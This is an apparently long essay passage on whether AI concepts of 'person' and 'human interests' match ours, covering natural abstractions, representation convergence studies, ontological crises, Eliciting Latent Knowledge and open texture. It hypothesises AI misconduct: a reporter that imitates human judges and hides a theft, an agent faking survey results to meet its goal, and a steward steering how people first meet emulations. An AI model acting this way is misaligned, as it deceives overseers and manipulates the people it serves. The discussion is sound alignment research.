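To be a natural latent, "human interests" would have to be readable from several separate parts of the world. People's words and choices are obvious candidates. Suppose that half of all policies serve people's interests, and that words and choices each indicate correctly 90% of the time whether a policy does. Without any evidence, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a policy serves people's interests. Words alone reduce this to 0.47 bits, as do choices alone. If Bob's variable mediates perfectly between words and choices, the theorem implies that someone who knows its value has at most $2 \times 0.47$, or 0.94 bits, of uncertainty left. This is barely below the original one bit, so the theorem guarantees almost no reduction in uncertainty.

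With 99% accuracy the limit would be about 0.16 bits, which is useful. Wentworth and Lorell suggest another way to reduce the error, which is to group many observations into two large bundles. If each bundle contained five signs that were each 90% accurate and made their mistakes independently, the limit would be no more than about 0.14 bits.

In practice, the signs are often wrong in the same way. Advertising affects both what people say they want and what they buy, so collecting more statements and purchases wouldn't remove the error. Emulations whose preferences someone has edited would be an extreme case, because both their words and their choices would show perfect contentment. Preference satisfaction is then what the two sources reliably share, and the theorem would protect that concept even if human interests include more.

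The theorem shows that Bob's variables determine Alice's, but even if interests were perfectly redundant, it would put no limit on how complicated the translation is. Her concept might be spread over thousands of his, with no single part of his mind corresponding to it, and an inspector using a probe could easily miss it.

An AI can also have a concept that translates into ours without having it as a goal, just as it can know what "honesty" means without being honest. An AI steward might have a perfect concept of human interests only because it needs one to predict how voters will behave.

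### What neural networks have in common

The mathematics shows what would follow if agents met certain conditions, but experiments are needed to show whether real networks converge. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of the world.

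Much of Huh and colleagues' evidence came from comparing language models with vision models. They used about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten others whose captions a language model represented most similarly. If the two models had nothing in common, the lists would overlap by about 1%. The actual overlap was higher, and it grew as the language models became more capable.

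In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Larger models have more activations per layer, which raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two models with 40 layers each offer 1,600 pairs, so one pair may match well by chance. To measure these effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and used the resulting scores as a baseline.

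They applied this correction to 204 pairs of models. One measure of overall similarity correlated at 0.86 with the language models' capability before the correction and at 0.45 after it. For the overlap between lists of neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the paired models became more similar in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

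This difference could matter a great deal to a steward. Suppose two minds both consider surgery and death the familiar things most similar to a destructive brain scan. In the first mind, the scan's distance is 1.0 from surgery and 1.1 from death. In the second, the distances are 1.0 and 5.0. The scan has the same nearest neighbours in the same order in both minds, but only the first mind would hesitate before approving several billion scans.

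Researchers have since disputed how far the agreement extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important distinction is between relationships and distances, rather than between local and overall structure. The team linked all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then compared which links the models shared. This agreement also survived the correction and generally grew with the models' capability, but it became much weaker when the linked items also had to be at similar distances in both models.

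Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, compared these studies and found problems on both sides. About 88% of the links that the models shared in such networks joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeated the old one. The correction for the number of layers can also hide a trend. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the trend returned to its original direction. They conclude that whether overall structure converges remains an open question.

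They also examined a report that the overlap between neighbour lists falls sharply when researchers use many more pictures. This happens at least partly because the ten nearest neighbours among a million pictures are much more alike than the ten nearest among a thousand, so the comparison demands finer distinctions. When the lists grew in proportion to the number of pictures, the overlap stayed nearly constant. The models seem to share broad groupings more reliably than fine distinctions, and decisions about copied minds require fine distinctions within the broad group of living people.

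These results support some kind of convergence, but they compare models with other models, not with people. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Kaj Sotala cites evidence about people from a 2011 brain-scan experiment, in which volunteers saw names and drawings of tools and dwellings. The researchers trained a classifier on the brain activity of all but one volunteer as they read the names, then used it to identify whether the remaining volunteer was looking at a drawing of a tool or a dwelling. It succeeded reliably for 8 of the 12 volunteers. People evidently represent these objects in similar ways, but that may be because they have similar brains.

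None of this shows why the models agree. They might have found structure that exists in the world, or they might have copied human concepts, since people took the photographs and wrote the captions. Maxwell expects copying to explain much of the agreement. Learning the concepts that English speakers use helps a model predict English captions, whether or not those concepts are natural. Either explanation could also account for the 0.84 correlation between different models' arrangements of values.

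Which explanation is right matters a great deal for unprecedented cases, though hardly at all for familiar ones. If the agreement between human and AI concepts comes from the structure of the world, it might extend to cases that human texts don't cover, but it probably won't if the AI copied our concepts from those texts.

### Whether values are natural abstractions

People who accept the hypothesis for trees and temperature often doubt it for values. One commenter on Wentworth's post argues that a concept can be natural only if it depends mainly on the thing it describes. The concept of a tree does, but the concept of justice probably also depends on our social instincts, which came from a long and partly accidental evolutionary history. A mind with a different history would have no reason to develop the same instincts.

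Concepts also depend on what people use them for. Sotala's example is traditional Polynesian navigation, in which sailors travelling between two islands follow the apparent movement of a third island against the stars. Some anthropologists thought the third island was a refuge for emergencies, but it may not exist. The navigators had great difficulty understanding Western maps. Both groups were human and crossed the same kind of sea, but their concepts differed so much that neither could easily understand the other.

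Wentworth accepts that a mind's purposes affect which concepts it uses. For example, an alien with no interest in the Earth's surface wouldn't have a concept of trees. But he thinks purposes only determine which concepts a mind uses from a fixed set, because natural abstractions are discrete and there is no natural concept that is almost "tree" but slightly different. He compares this to sorting points on a page into clusters. One method might find six clusters and another three, but there is no continuous range of clusterings in between.

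The best evidence for his view is how easily people learn words. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every way of grouping things. Hu (2025) similarly observes in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* that adults who have never seen an avocado can learn what one is from a few examples or a short description, and that speakers of English and Chinese can match their words for "horse" with one line in a dictionary.

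Hu adds that this is easy only when both sides have similar experience. Explaining horses to people who have never seen one takes a long description of the animal's body and behaviour. No one has lived among copied minds, so on that subject everyone is like the people who have never seen a horse. Hu also points out that concepts change as people learn more, as when astronomers stopped calling Pluto a planet.

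If Wentworth is right that the possible concepts are discrete, a certificate would be considerably easier to establish. Testers would need to distinguish only a few candidates, such as one person per body, one per original or one per copy, rather than an endless range of mixtures, and a few good questions might be enough. But they would still need to know which candidate people mean, and with no mixtures in between, a wrong choice would be a large mistake.

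Sotala and Wentworth disagree about why American law on land ownership changed after the invention of the aeroplane. The law had held that landowners also owned everything above their land, to an indefinite height, which would have let them forbid flights overhead. Sotala thinks people redefined ownership because the old concept had started to interfere with something else they valued. Wentworth thinks people had the right concept all along but had defined it poorly.

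Sotala's account seems more convincing here. Before aeroplanes, nothing depended on who controlled the air a mile up, and it is hard to see what could have made one answer already correct. If the change had gone the other way, people might now think it obvious that airlines must pay every farmer whose land they fly over. Wentworth's account fits better where people quickly agree that a definition has missed the point, as they probably would if a law counted a diary model as a survivor.

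The case for values being natural is stronger for what people care about than for how they weigh those things. People everywhere need water and food, feel pain, and depend on others. These facts help anyone predict human behaviour, including an AI with no sympathy for us. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), a later post by Wentworth, extends this to values themselves. The commenter argues that treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them, so a capable AI should represent those goals, and perhaps even what people would come to value after more thought. Another commenter replies that what even one person would endorse after more thought may not be coherent enough to extend to very unfamiliar circumstances.

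Powerful agents can also make a concept natural by acting on it, as a commenter points out and Wentworth agrees. Nothing in physics corresponds to a property boundary, but anyone predicting where people will build fences needs the concept. A steward would have this power. If it treated each original as one person, however many copies were running, votes, contracts and pensions would soon follow that rule. Its concept would become the most useful one for predicting society, and later minds would converge on it. Their agreement would not be evidence that the steward had been right.

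### Where Wentworth and Yudkowsky differ

Wentworth thinks that most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger of AI stems from their different views of this hypothesis. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he describes Yudkowsky as expecting AIs to think in fundamentally alien concepts, at least where it matters. Wentworth gives this a probability of 10 to 20%.

Wentworth says that if he believed AIs would not share human concepts, he would find a 99% chance of catastrophe reasonable. An AI that could not represent human concepts could not hold human values or reliably follow instructions, because instructions use the same concepts. This would undermine both the steward and the safer kind of assistant that Carlsmith recommends. Such an AI might want to keep "humans" around but, having its own idea of what humans are, replace us with something that takes fewer resources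 to maintain. The diary models are a small version of this. If humans and AIs do broadly converge on the same concepts, Wentworth thinks the usual technical approaches to alignment become possible again.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is more moderate than this description. He would not be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts about possible actions, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". Ease is not a property of the environment, and an AI that has nothing like effort may have no such concept. He considers human values heavily reflective.

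Other commenters tried to clarify the distinction. One listed "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective. Another objected that people disagree about who is married depending on how much weight they give to religion, law and custom. A third pointed out that many of our values concern our own experiences, such as joy and pain, or control over our own futures. A robot that only wanted less blue in the world would have much simpler values, because they wouldn't need to refer to its own mind.

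An AI could still learn our reflective concepts by observing us, as a biologist can learn what an unfamiliar animal finds frightening. Language models already use "easy to understand" competently, which counts against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's view. But this kind of learning depends on examples of people using the concept. A person judging a new situation can also imagine being in it and notice how they feel, a source of answers the AI may lack.

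Yudkowsky adds that his bigger disagreement with Wentworth is probably about whether present methods can reliably point an AI at any chosen goal, even if it has the right concept. Wentworth replies that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. Both therefore think a shared concept would be only part of a solution.

Of the four words in the scan proposal, "interests" is clearly reflective, because it concerns what a life is like for the one living it. "Death" is partly reflective for anyone who thinks death is bad because experience ends. An AI and a human engineer will probably agree about the physical facts of a scan, such as which tissue it destroys and which memories the program keeps. Convergence gives much less reason to expect them to agree about whether the customer has lost anything.

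Emulation could also make humans' concepts diverge from one another. One commenter suggests that if a simulation were imperfect and its hardware affected how the uploaded mind worked, that mind's reflective concepts might drift from those of people with brains. A steward that approved the scans could then find that living people and uploaded people meant different things by "interests", and that it could not match both concepts.

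## When the AI's picture of the world changes

New evidence can lead an AI to abandon concepts that its goals are still defined in, which is called an ontological crisis. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a person who loses faith in God and finds that many of their aims no longer make sense. A steward AI could have such a crisis over the concept of a person. If it came to describe society in terms of bodies, stored memories and running programs, it might predict events very well but be unable to work out how many people a policy would help.

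### A goal about atoms

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), the original paper on the subject, gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent scores each possible future by the motion of its atoms. Its designers then replace its model with a quantum one. The new model makes better predictions, but atoms are not basic objects in quantum physics, and the model may not include them at all. If it doesn't, the agent can't apply its scoring rule.

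A physicist could repair this goal, because quantum physics has its own definition of temperature. New theories often come with a translation of this kind. De Blanc wanted a systematic procedure for translating a goal between models without a physicist's help.

One way to avoid the problem is to define the goal by what the agent perceives, since its sensors stay the same when its theories change. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for example, maximises a reward signal it receives. De Blanc rejects this approach because the signal only stands in for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. A steward whose goal was high readings on a public health survey would never have an ontological crisis, but it could reach that goal by faking the results.

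### Translating between two models

De Blanc considers simple models with a limited number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. For each action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states. Another table, $A$, gives the probabilities of each observation in each state.

The agent has scores, $U_0$, for the states of its old model and needs scores for the states of its new one. De Blanc's solution is a map, $\phi$, that turns each new state $s$ into a set of probabilities over the old states $r$. The new score is the average of the old scores:

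$$U_1(s) = \sum_r \phi(r \mid s)\,U_0(r)$$

To find a good $\phi$, he also uses a map in the opposite direction, $\psi$, and looks for a pair that lets each model stand in for the other. Someone could then translate a new state into old terms, use the old model to predict the result of an action, translate the prediction back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations. The best pair of maps makes this total as small as possible:

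$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\Vert\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\Vert\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \right] + D(A_1 \,\Vert\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\Vert\, A_1\psi)$$

The subscripts 0 and 1 mean the old and new models. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two tables of probabilities are identical and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first. If the new model is just the old one with different labels, an exact match makes the total zero.

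### A corridor with an extra location

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. His program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The best result from ten runs gives these translations:

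| New location | What the agent sees | Probability of each old location | Score if the goal is the right end | Score if the goal is the second location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left end | First: 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Neither end | Second: 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Neither end | Second: 0.503, third: 0.496 | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | Neither end | Third: 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Right end | Fourth: 1 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of De Blanc's agent is to stand at the right end of the corridor, and this has a clear translation in the longer corridor. The goal could have been translated as standing at location 4, because the old right end was also three steps from the left end. But the agent sees the right end only from location 5, so matching observations between the old and new corridors identifies location 5 as the goal.

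The same map gives a less clear result for an agent that wants to stand at the second location. In the old corridor, that location was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new corridor, location 2 fits the first description and location 3 fits the second, and the view is the same from both. Location 2 gets the full score, since one step left brings the left end into view, but location 3 gets about half. The translation is clear where an observation at the location or one step away identifies it, and ambiguous in the middle of the corridor, where no nearby observation does.

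Because location 3 scores 0.503, the agent would prefer standing there for certain to a 40% chance of reaching location 2, though nothing in its original goal supports that choice. Exploring further wouldn't help, because the agent already knows everything about the new corridor. There is no hidden fact about whether location 3 is really the old second location, so the score isn't the probability that it is.

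"Person" resembles the second location, because a destructive scan separates the body from the memories, which used to go together. A steward that used de Blanc's method might count a scanned customer as half a survivor and then trade two scanned customers against one hospital patient. People who disagree about emulation mostly think the customer either has survived or hasn't, so perhaps nobody would accept this compromise.

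An unambiguous translation can also be wrong. The method matches states by what they lead to and what the agent can observe. If a steward observed people only through their messages, the method would unambiguously translate a diary model that sent the right messages into "living customer".

### What the method leaves out

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. It works only when both models have a finite number of states and share the same observations and actions. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents that get new sensors or new ways to act. New ways to act matter for the scan proposal, because a model of ordinary life has no action that corresponds to copying a person.

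When jimrandomh (2011) posted the abstract in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought it was highly premature to look for specific algorithms, since changing ontologies involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which table comes first. Both complaints seem fair, though de Blanc says he meant only to open the subject.

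In some cases it is hard even for a person to choose a translation. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, imagines an AI that cares only about people who exist now and whose programmer thought in terms of Newton's physics. In relativity, "now" has no single meaning for distant places. Two observers who move relative to each other at speed $v$ disagree about what time it is at a distance $d$ by about

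$$\Delta t = \frac{v\,d}{c^2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. For the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, a relative speed of 30 kilometres per second gives a disagreement of about 250 years. If people had settled there, two copies of the AI could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a whole generation of settlers mattered yet. Even the Earth's rotation could move distant people in and out of the AI's concern.

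The post discusses several repairs. The AI could use one standard clock for everybody, count only people whose births it could in principle have observed, or drop the rule and work out what its programmer had hoped to achieve with it. The first repair stays closest to the programmer's words, and the last stays closest to the programmer's reasons. According to the post, all of them are counterintuitive in some way.

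### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

De Blanc's method compares models that someone has already written out state by state. If an AI has learned its own model, people must first find the thing they care about inside it, which is called the ontology identification problem. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) posed a version of this problem with a deliberately simple goal. He asked how to design an agent with practically unlimited computing power that would make as much diamond as possible. In diamond, each carbon atom bonds to four others, so the goal seems to involve no difficult questions about values.

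Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* explains why even this is hard. We may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, and even if we did, we might not know how the AI represents it. AIXI, for example, considers every program that might predict its observations. The best program could store its picture of the world in any form, and we have no general rule for finding diamonds in it. Rewarding the AI for seeing diamonds doesn't work either, since it could put a picture of one in front of its camera.

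Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and allow the AI to consider only models made of atoms. They store each atom as a number for its type, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. Carbon is type 6, so the AI can count diamond by counting type-6 atoms bonded to four other type-6 atoms. Then experiments reveal that atoms have parts. A person would decide that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and would keep counting diamond as before. But this AI can't consider a model that contains protons. Its simplest available explanation is that its observations come from an enormous computer, built out of indivisible atoms, that is simulating nuclear physics. It would then try to make diamonds in the world outside that imaginary computer, and would no longer count the diamonds in our world.

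Even an AI that could redefine carbon in terms of protons would still have to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two more neutrons, so the question wouldn't come up until the AI knew about neutrons. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we think of a mind as a set of abilities, we have to decide how to treat a creature that can plan and feel empathy but has no human language. A new definition in terms of parts can settle such cases without anyone noticing. A steward might redefine "person" as "a continuing set of memories and habits" to make its predictions more efficient, and approve the scans as a result.

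### Whether there is a crisis at all

Some people object that an AI whose beliefs and goals both use a fixed ontology would never go through a crisis of this kind, because it can never abandon that ontology. Like the diamond maker, it either becomes more and more confused or finds a way to describe the new evidence in the old terms, so its goal stays well defined. They are right about that design, which differs from de Blanc's agent, but it is no safer, because the AI never notices a problem and its goal no longer concerns the world we live in.

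Commenters on Arbital's article argue that the problem comes from using diamond as the example, which tempts us to write out a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it. Nobody would build a real system that way, they say. An AI would learn a word such as "programmer" from experience, and the same learning would adjust the word's meaning as its understanding of physics improved. Similarly, children learn to recognise water years before they hear about molecules, and they can still recognise it after studying chemistry.

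The crisis may also be a late and extreme case of the ordinary problem of applying values to new situations, which an AI faces from the start. If it generalises badly, this will matter long before its understanding of physics changes radically. An AI that has generalised well through many smaller changes will probably cope with a large one.

These objections are persuasive about physics, since a steward that learned a new theory of particles would be unlikely to forget what a patient was. They are less reassuring about copied minds, because an AI's record of adapting well covers only familiar cases. Still, the objections suggest that an ontological crisis is less a separate danger than another way for a concept's extension to go wrong, caused by a change in the AI's model instead of by events.

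An AI could also treat its old concept as evidence of what people value rather than as a definition. In *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, abramdemski (2025) asks what to learn from a model known to be wrong. School pupils learn that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, which is false but useful. Similarly, quality-adjusted life years, a score health economists use to combine length and quality of life, are a decent toy model of human values. An AI that learned from unlimited examples of this score would copy its mistakes. abramdemski suggests that each example should only shift the odds, perhaps from 2:1 to 4:1 (from 67% to 80% probability), and that the toy model's total influence should have a limit.

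A health steward built this way would be less likely to reach absurd conclusions by following an outdated definition. But it would need another source of evidence, and abramdemski doesn't think the proposal gives more hope of generalising to new kinds of cases.

### Networks without a list of entities

A neural network has no explicit list of what it believes exists. A language model can discuss quantum fields, chemistry and marriage in one conversation, so the discovery that people consist of atoms is unlikely to disrupt its picture of the world. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, also think a deep mismatch over physics is unlikely. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which some of an AI's thinking doesn't correspond to anything people would recognise as a concept.

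The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. Its developers train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. A person's model might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The AI's model might instead have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. An honest reporter would search those points for the diamond and translate the result into our terms. A different reporter could answer with what a person watching the video would believe. Both reporters give the same answers whenever people can judge correctly, but only the honest one reveals a theft that the camera doesn't show.

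The developers might try to get the honest reporter by penalising complicated ones. But an honest reporter has to translate the AI's model, which becomes more complicated as the model gets larger and less like ours, while imitating a person's judgment takes about the same effort however the AI thinks. If the model is strange enough, the penalty favours the reporter that imitates people. If officials asked that reporter whether a diary model's customer had survived, it would give the answer a family would give after reading the messages.

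Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that training an AI on correct feedback doesn't guarantee that it will report honestly. If training doesn't favor one equally capable system over another, and the human judges would make mistakes on some cases outside training, the result may be a system that imitates the judges, even though they made no mistakes during training. The proof assumes that the AI and people use the same variables, so it covers a case with no mismatch between their ontologies. The paper leaves open what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the AI's model.

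Experiments on planetary orbits suggest that a network may not have a single picture of the world to translate. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learned to predict the paths of planets accurately. When the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed between slices of the data. The network had learned a collection of local rules. If a steward's concept of a person were like this, a change in its picture of the world might affect its decisions about hospitals but not about voting, and no single moment would count as the crisis.

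In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), transformers learned different models of the same planetary motion depending on how many earlier positions they could see. With a long series of positions, a transformer fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did. With only the last two, it learned something closer to Newton's account, in which a planet's next movement depends on its current position and velocity. Developers who retrain a steward to read longer documents might therefore unintentionally change how it represents people, even if it learns no new facts about them. Arbital contains a similar prediction, that an AI will find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

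### Looking for the cause of an observation

When nobody knows how an AI represents something, one approach is to look for whatever explains the signs of that thing. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that travels diagonally across the grid.

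Imagine scientists who don't know the rules and have two sensors, A and B. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the sensors were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on about 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that some object travels from A to B. They train a network to predict the readings and look for the part of its computation that explains the extra coincidences. If the same explanation covers a new pair of readings, they count that pair as a glider.

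The explanation also includes how gliders normally arise, which is by chance when the grid first fills. The method may therefore reject real gliders that come from glider guns, patterns that produce gliders one after another. The Alignment Research Center suggests looking for the latest event that caused both sensors to fire, which would leave out the glider's earlier history, but it isn't sure that this will work.

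An emulated person would be in the same position as a glider from a gun. Everyone in the data was born, so a method that looked for the usual cause of human speech and behaviour would probably flag the emulation as an anomaly. It should flag a diary model too. The flags would be a sensible reason to refer both cases to people, but they wouldn't distinguish a survivor with an unusual origin from an imitation.

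### What to look for in a certificate

A judge could first check whether inspectors found the steward's concept of a person in a form that depends on its old model of the world. A certificate might report that one feature in the network responds to persons, but as with any probe, that finding might not hold after further training. Arbital says that programmers who locate a concept by inspecting a model might need to inspect it again after every ontological shift. A useful certificate would therefore name the version it covers and list the changes that would invalidate it, such as retraining or a new kind of being in the steward's records.

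Inspectors could instead write a description of their target and repeat the search whenever the model changes. Arbital proposes something similar for diamond, which a program might recognise by its pattern of bonds. But a description of persons could carry over assumptions from the old model. A search for living bodies with memories would miss emulations, while a search for whatever answers messages would include the diary models. The judge could ask for several descriptions that agree on all living people and compare what each one includes in a world with copies.

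Inspectors could also use de Blanc's two maps to translate a new state into old terms and back again, then check whether they return to the state they started from. In the corridor, both ends always return to themselves. Location 3 returns to itself only 28% of the time and becomes location 2 or 4 about 36% of the time each. De Blanc considers the overall result close to a perfect return, but the middle of the corridor falls well short of that. A poor return would be a sign that the old concept combined things that the new model separates. But this also happens whenever the new model adds detail, so people would have to decide which of the lost distinctions matter.

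The judge should also expect some changes to be hard to see. According to LessWrong, a change of ontology could go undetected until something goes wrong. A steward that had slightly redefined "person" could run hospitals well for years without anyone noticing, though one whose goals had become nonsense would probably attract attention quickly.

Telling the steward to ask people when it is unsure would help, but this instruction also relies on a concept that could change. Arbital describes an AI that must consult its programmers but can no longer identify them in its new model of the world. If the steward has to consult the health minister, and someone scans the minister and runs three copies, the steward must decide what makes someone the same person before it knows whom to ask. People could reduce this risk by deciding in advance who keeps the authority if an official is copied.

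All these checks assume that the concept has a correct boundary. *implications of automated ontology identification* asks how a method that learns from a limited set of human answers could ever find that boundary in new cases, since the answers don't contain it. One reply in the discussion is that the information comes from assuming a true boundary exists. That assumption is reasonable when the question is whether a diamond is still in a vault, but much more doubtful when the question is whether one person has become a thousand.

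## When human concepts give no settled answer

An AI's concept of human interests can match ours in a new case only if ours settles that case, and sometimes it doesn't. In 1945, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most of our concepts for describing the world leave some possible cases undecided, a feature he called open texture.

### Definitions can't cover every case

Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say that a word has open texture if there could be something to which neither people's past use of the word nor any other fact determines whether it applies. One of Waismann's examples is a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. We could call it an extraordinary cat or a new species, and nothing anybody has said about cats so far makes either description wrong. Waismann's explanation, quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*,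 is that "we cannot foresee completely all the possible circumstances" in which a statement would be true.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can make it precise, for example by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. No such agreement removes open texture, because a definition only covers differences that the people who wrote it thought of. Waismann says we define gold well enough to tell it from other metals, but overlook the other directions in which we haven't defined it.

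Shapiro and Roberts borrow a more practical example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. "Mother" caused little trouble as long as the same woman produced the egg and carried the child. Fertility treatment made it possible for two women to share these roles, and Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother. The word had relied on the unstated fact that one woman did both, just as "person" relies on each body having one stream of memories.

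Many philosophers think that scientific words are an exception. On their view, "gold" refers to whatever underlying nature our samples of gold share, and science can discover what that is. Waismann asked what we would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation. Chemists already have a very similar case in radioactive gold, which they count as gold because its atoms have 79 protons. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes a related complaint, that Waismann doesn't properly separate points about meaning from points about what we can know. A steward AI should therefore be slow to conclude that a question has no answer, since people may not have found it yet.

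Shapiro and Roberts point out that the right way to classify things depends on what the classification is for. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Doctors, judges and election officials all use the word "person", and once minds can be copied, each profession may need to draw the boundary in a different place. Enough brain science might settle the scan proposal if "person", like "gold", had the same boundary for every purpose.

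Shapiro and Roberts also distinguish clarity from precision. A clear word is well defined in the situations where people use it, while a precise word is well defined in every conceivable situation. Ordinary language needs only clarity, so the human concept of a person isn't defective just because it gives no answer about a thousand copies. An AI whose concept gave a definite answer there would differ from us, even if it agreed with us everywhere else.

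### The islanders' first aeroplane

The order in which people meet new cases can decide how they extend a word. The philosopher Mark Wilson argued this in *Predicate Meets Property* (1982), and Jackman's *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (1999) adapts one of his examples. On a remote island, birds are the only things that fly. The islanders call them "aves", and believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. Nothing in their usage shows whether "ave" means "bird" or "flying thing".

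An islander named Edwin sees an aeroplane overhead and calls it an ave. When it lands, he finds that it isn't alive and concludes that some aves are not living things. If he had first seen it on the ground, he would have said that it wasn't an ave, and when it took off he would have concluded that other things besides aves can fly. Either way, Edwin thinks he is using the word as he always has.

The aeroplane is the same in both stories, and so is everything the islanders had said before it arrived. Edwin reasons equally well in both. He classifies the aeroplane before he notices that his two beliefs conflict, then gives up whichever belief doesn't fit that classification.

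Something similar happened with a real word, "Grant's zebra". Naturalists introduced it around 1820 for a kind of zebra in Kenya, and a few years later they named another kind, from what is now Zimbabwe, "Chapman's zebra". They later discovered that the two kinds interbreed near the Zambezi river and gradually blend into each other. Jackman thinks that if the naturalists had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. He reports that Wilson saw the same pattern in nearly every case where science enlarges our view of the world.

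Philosophers disagree about what "ave" meant before the aeroplane came. According to Jackman, Edwin's later usage settles what the word had meant all along. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that this would require Edwin to have some lasting belief about aves that already allowed for events he couldn't know about. On an alternative view, which Jackman takes from Hartry Field, the early word refers partly to birds and partly to flying things. A sentence is true if it is true on both readings and false if it is false on both. "Some aves are tasty" is therefore true, while "All aves lay eggs" is neither true nor false, because birds lay eggs but aeroplanes don't.

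On any of these views, an inspector who visited the island a year earlier could not have found the answer by studying what the islanders thought, but someone who controlled when and where the aeroplane appeared could have chosen the answer for them. A steward AI would have similar control over how people first met software minds. People might come to think of emulations as survivors if the first one they met was a dying grandmother who woke up and recognised her family, or as equipment if the first ones were ten thousand identical clerks for hire by the hour. The steward could license one use before the other and later report truthfully that it had followed human usage.

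Events can't give a word just any meaning, though. Jackman counts a meaning as open to a community only if it keeps enough of the community's firm beliefs and no rival meaning keeps significantly more of them. "Bird" and "flying thing" both meet these conditions as meanings of "aves". If Edwin started calling rocks "aves", he would be using the word to talk about something else.

### How ventilators split the concept of death

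For most of history, when a person's heart, breathing or brain function stopped, the other two soon stopped as well, so nobody had to decide which one defined death. Doctors could tell that someone had died by checking for a pulse and breathing.

A ventilator can supply enough oxygen to keep a patient's heart beating after the brain has stopped working for good. In 1952, during a polio epidemic in Copenhagen, the anaesthetist Bjørn Ibsen kept paralysed patients alive by having students pump air into their lungs by hand. Machines soon replaced the students, and hospitals began to use them for patients with severe brain injuries, including some whose brains had permanently stopped working. The French neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described 23 of these patients in 1959. They called the condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma, and didn't say that the patients were dead.

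In 1968, a Harvard Medical School committee led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher published *A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, which proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. Most members were doctors, but the committee also included a lawyer, a theologian and a historian of science. Under the proposal, a patient had to show no response even to intense pain, no movement, no reflexes, and no attempt to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would support the diagnosis. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out extreme cold and sedative drugs, which can produce the same signs.

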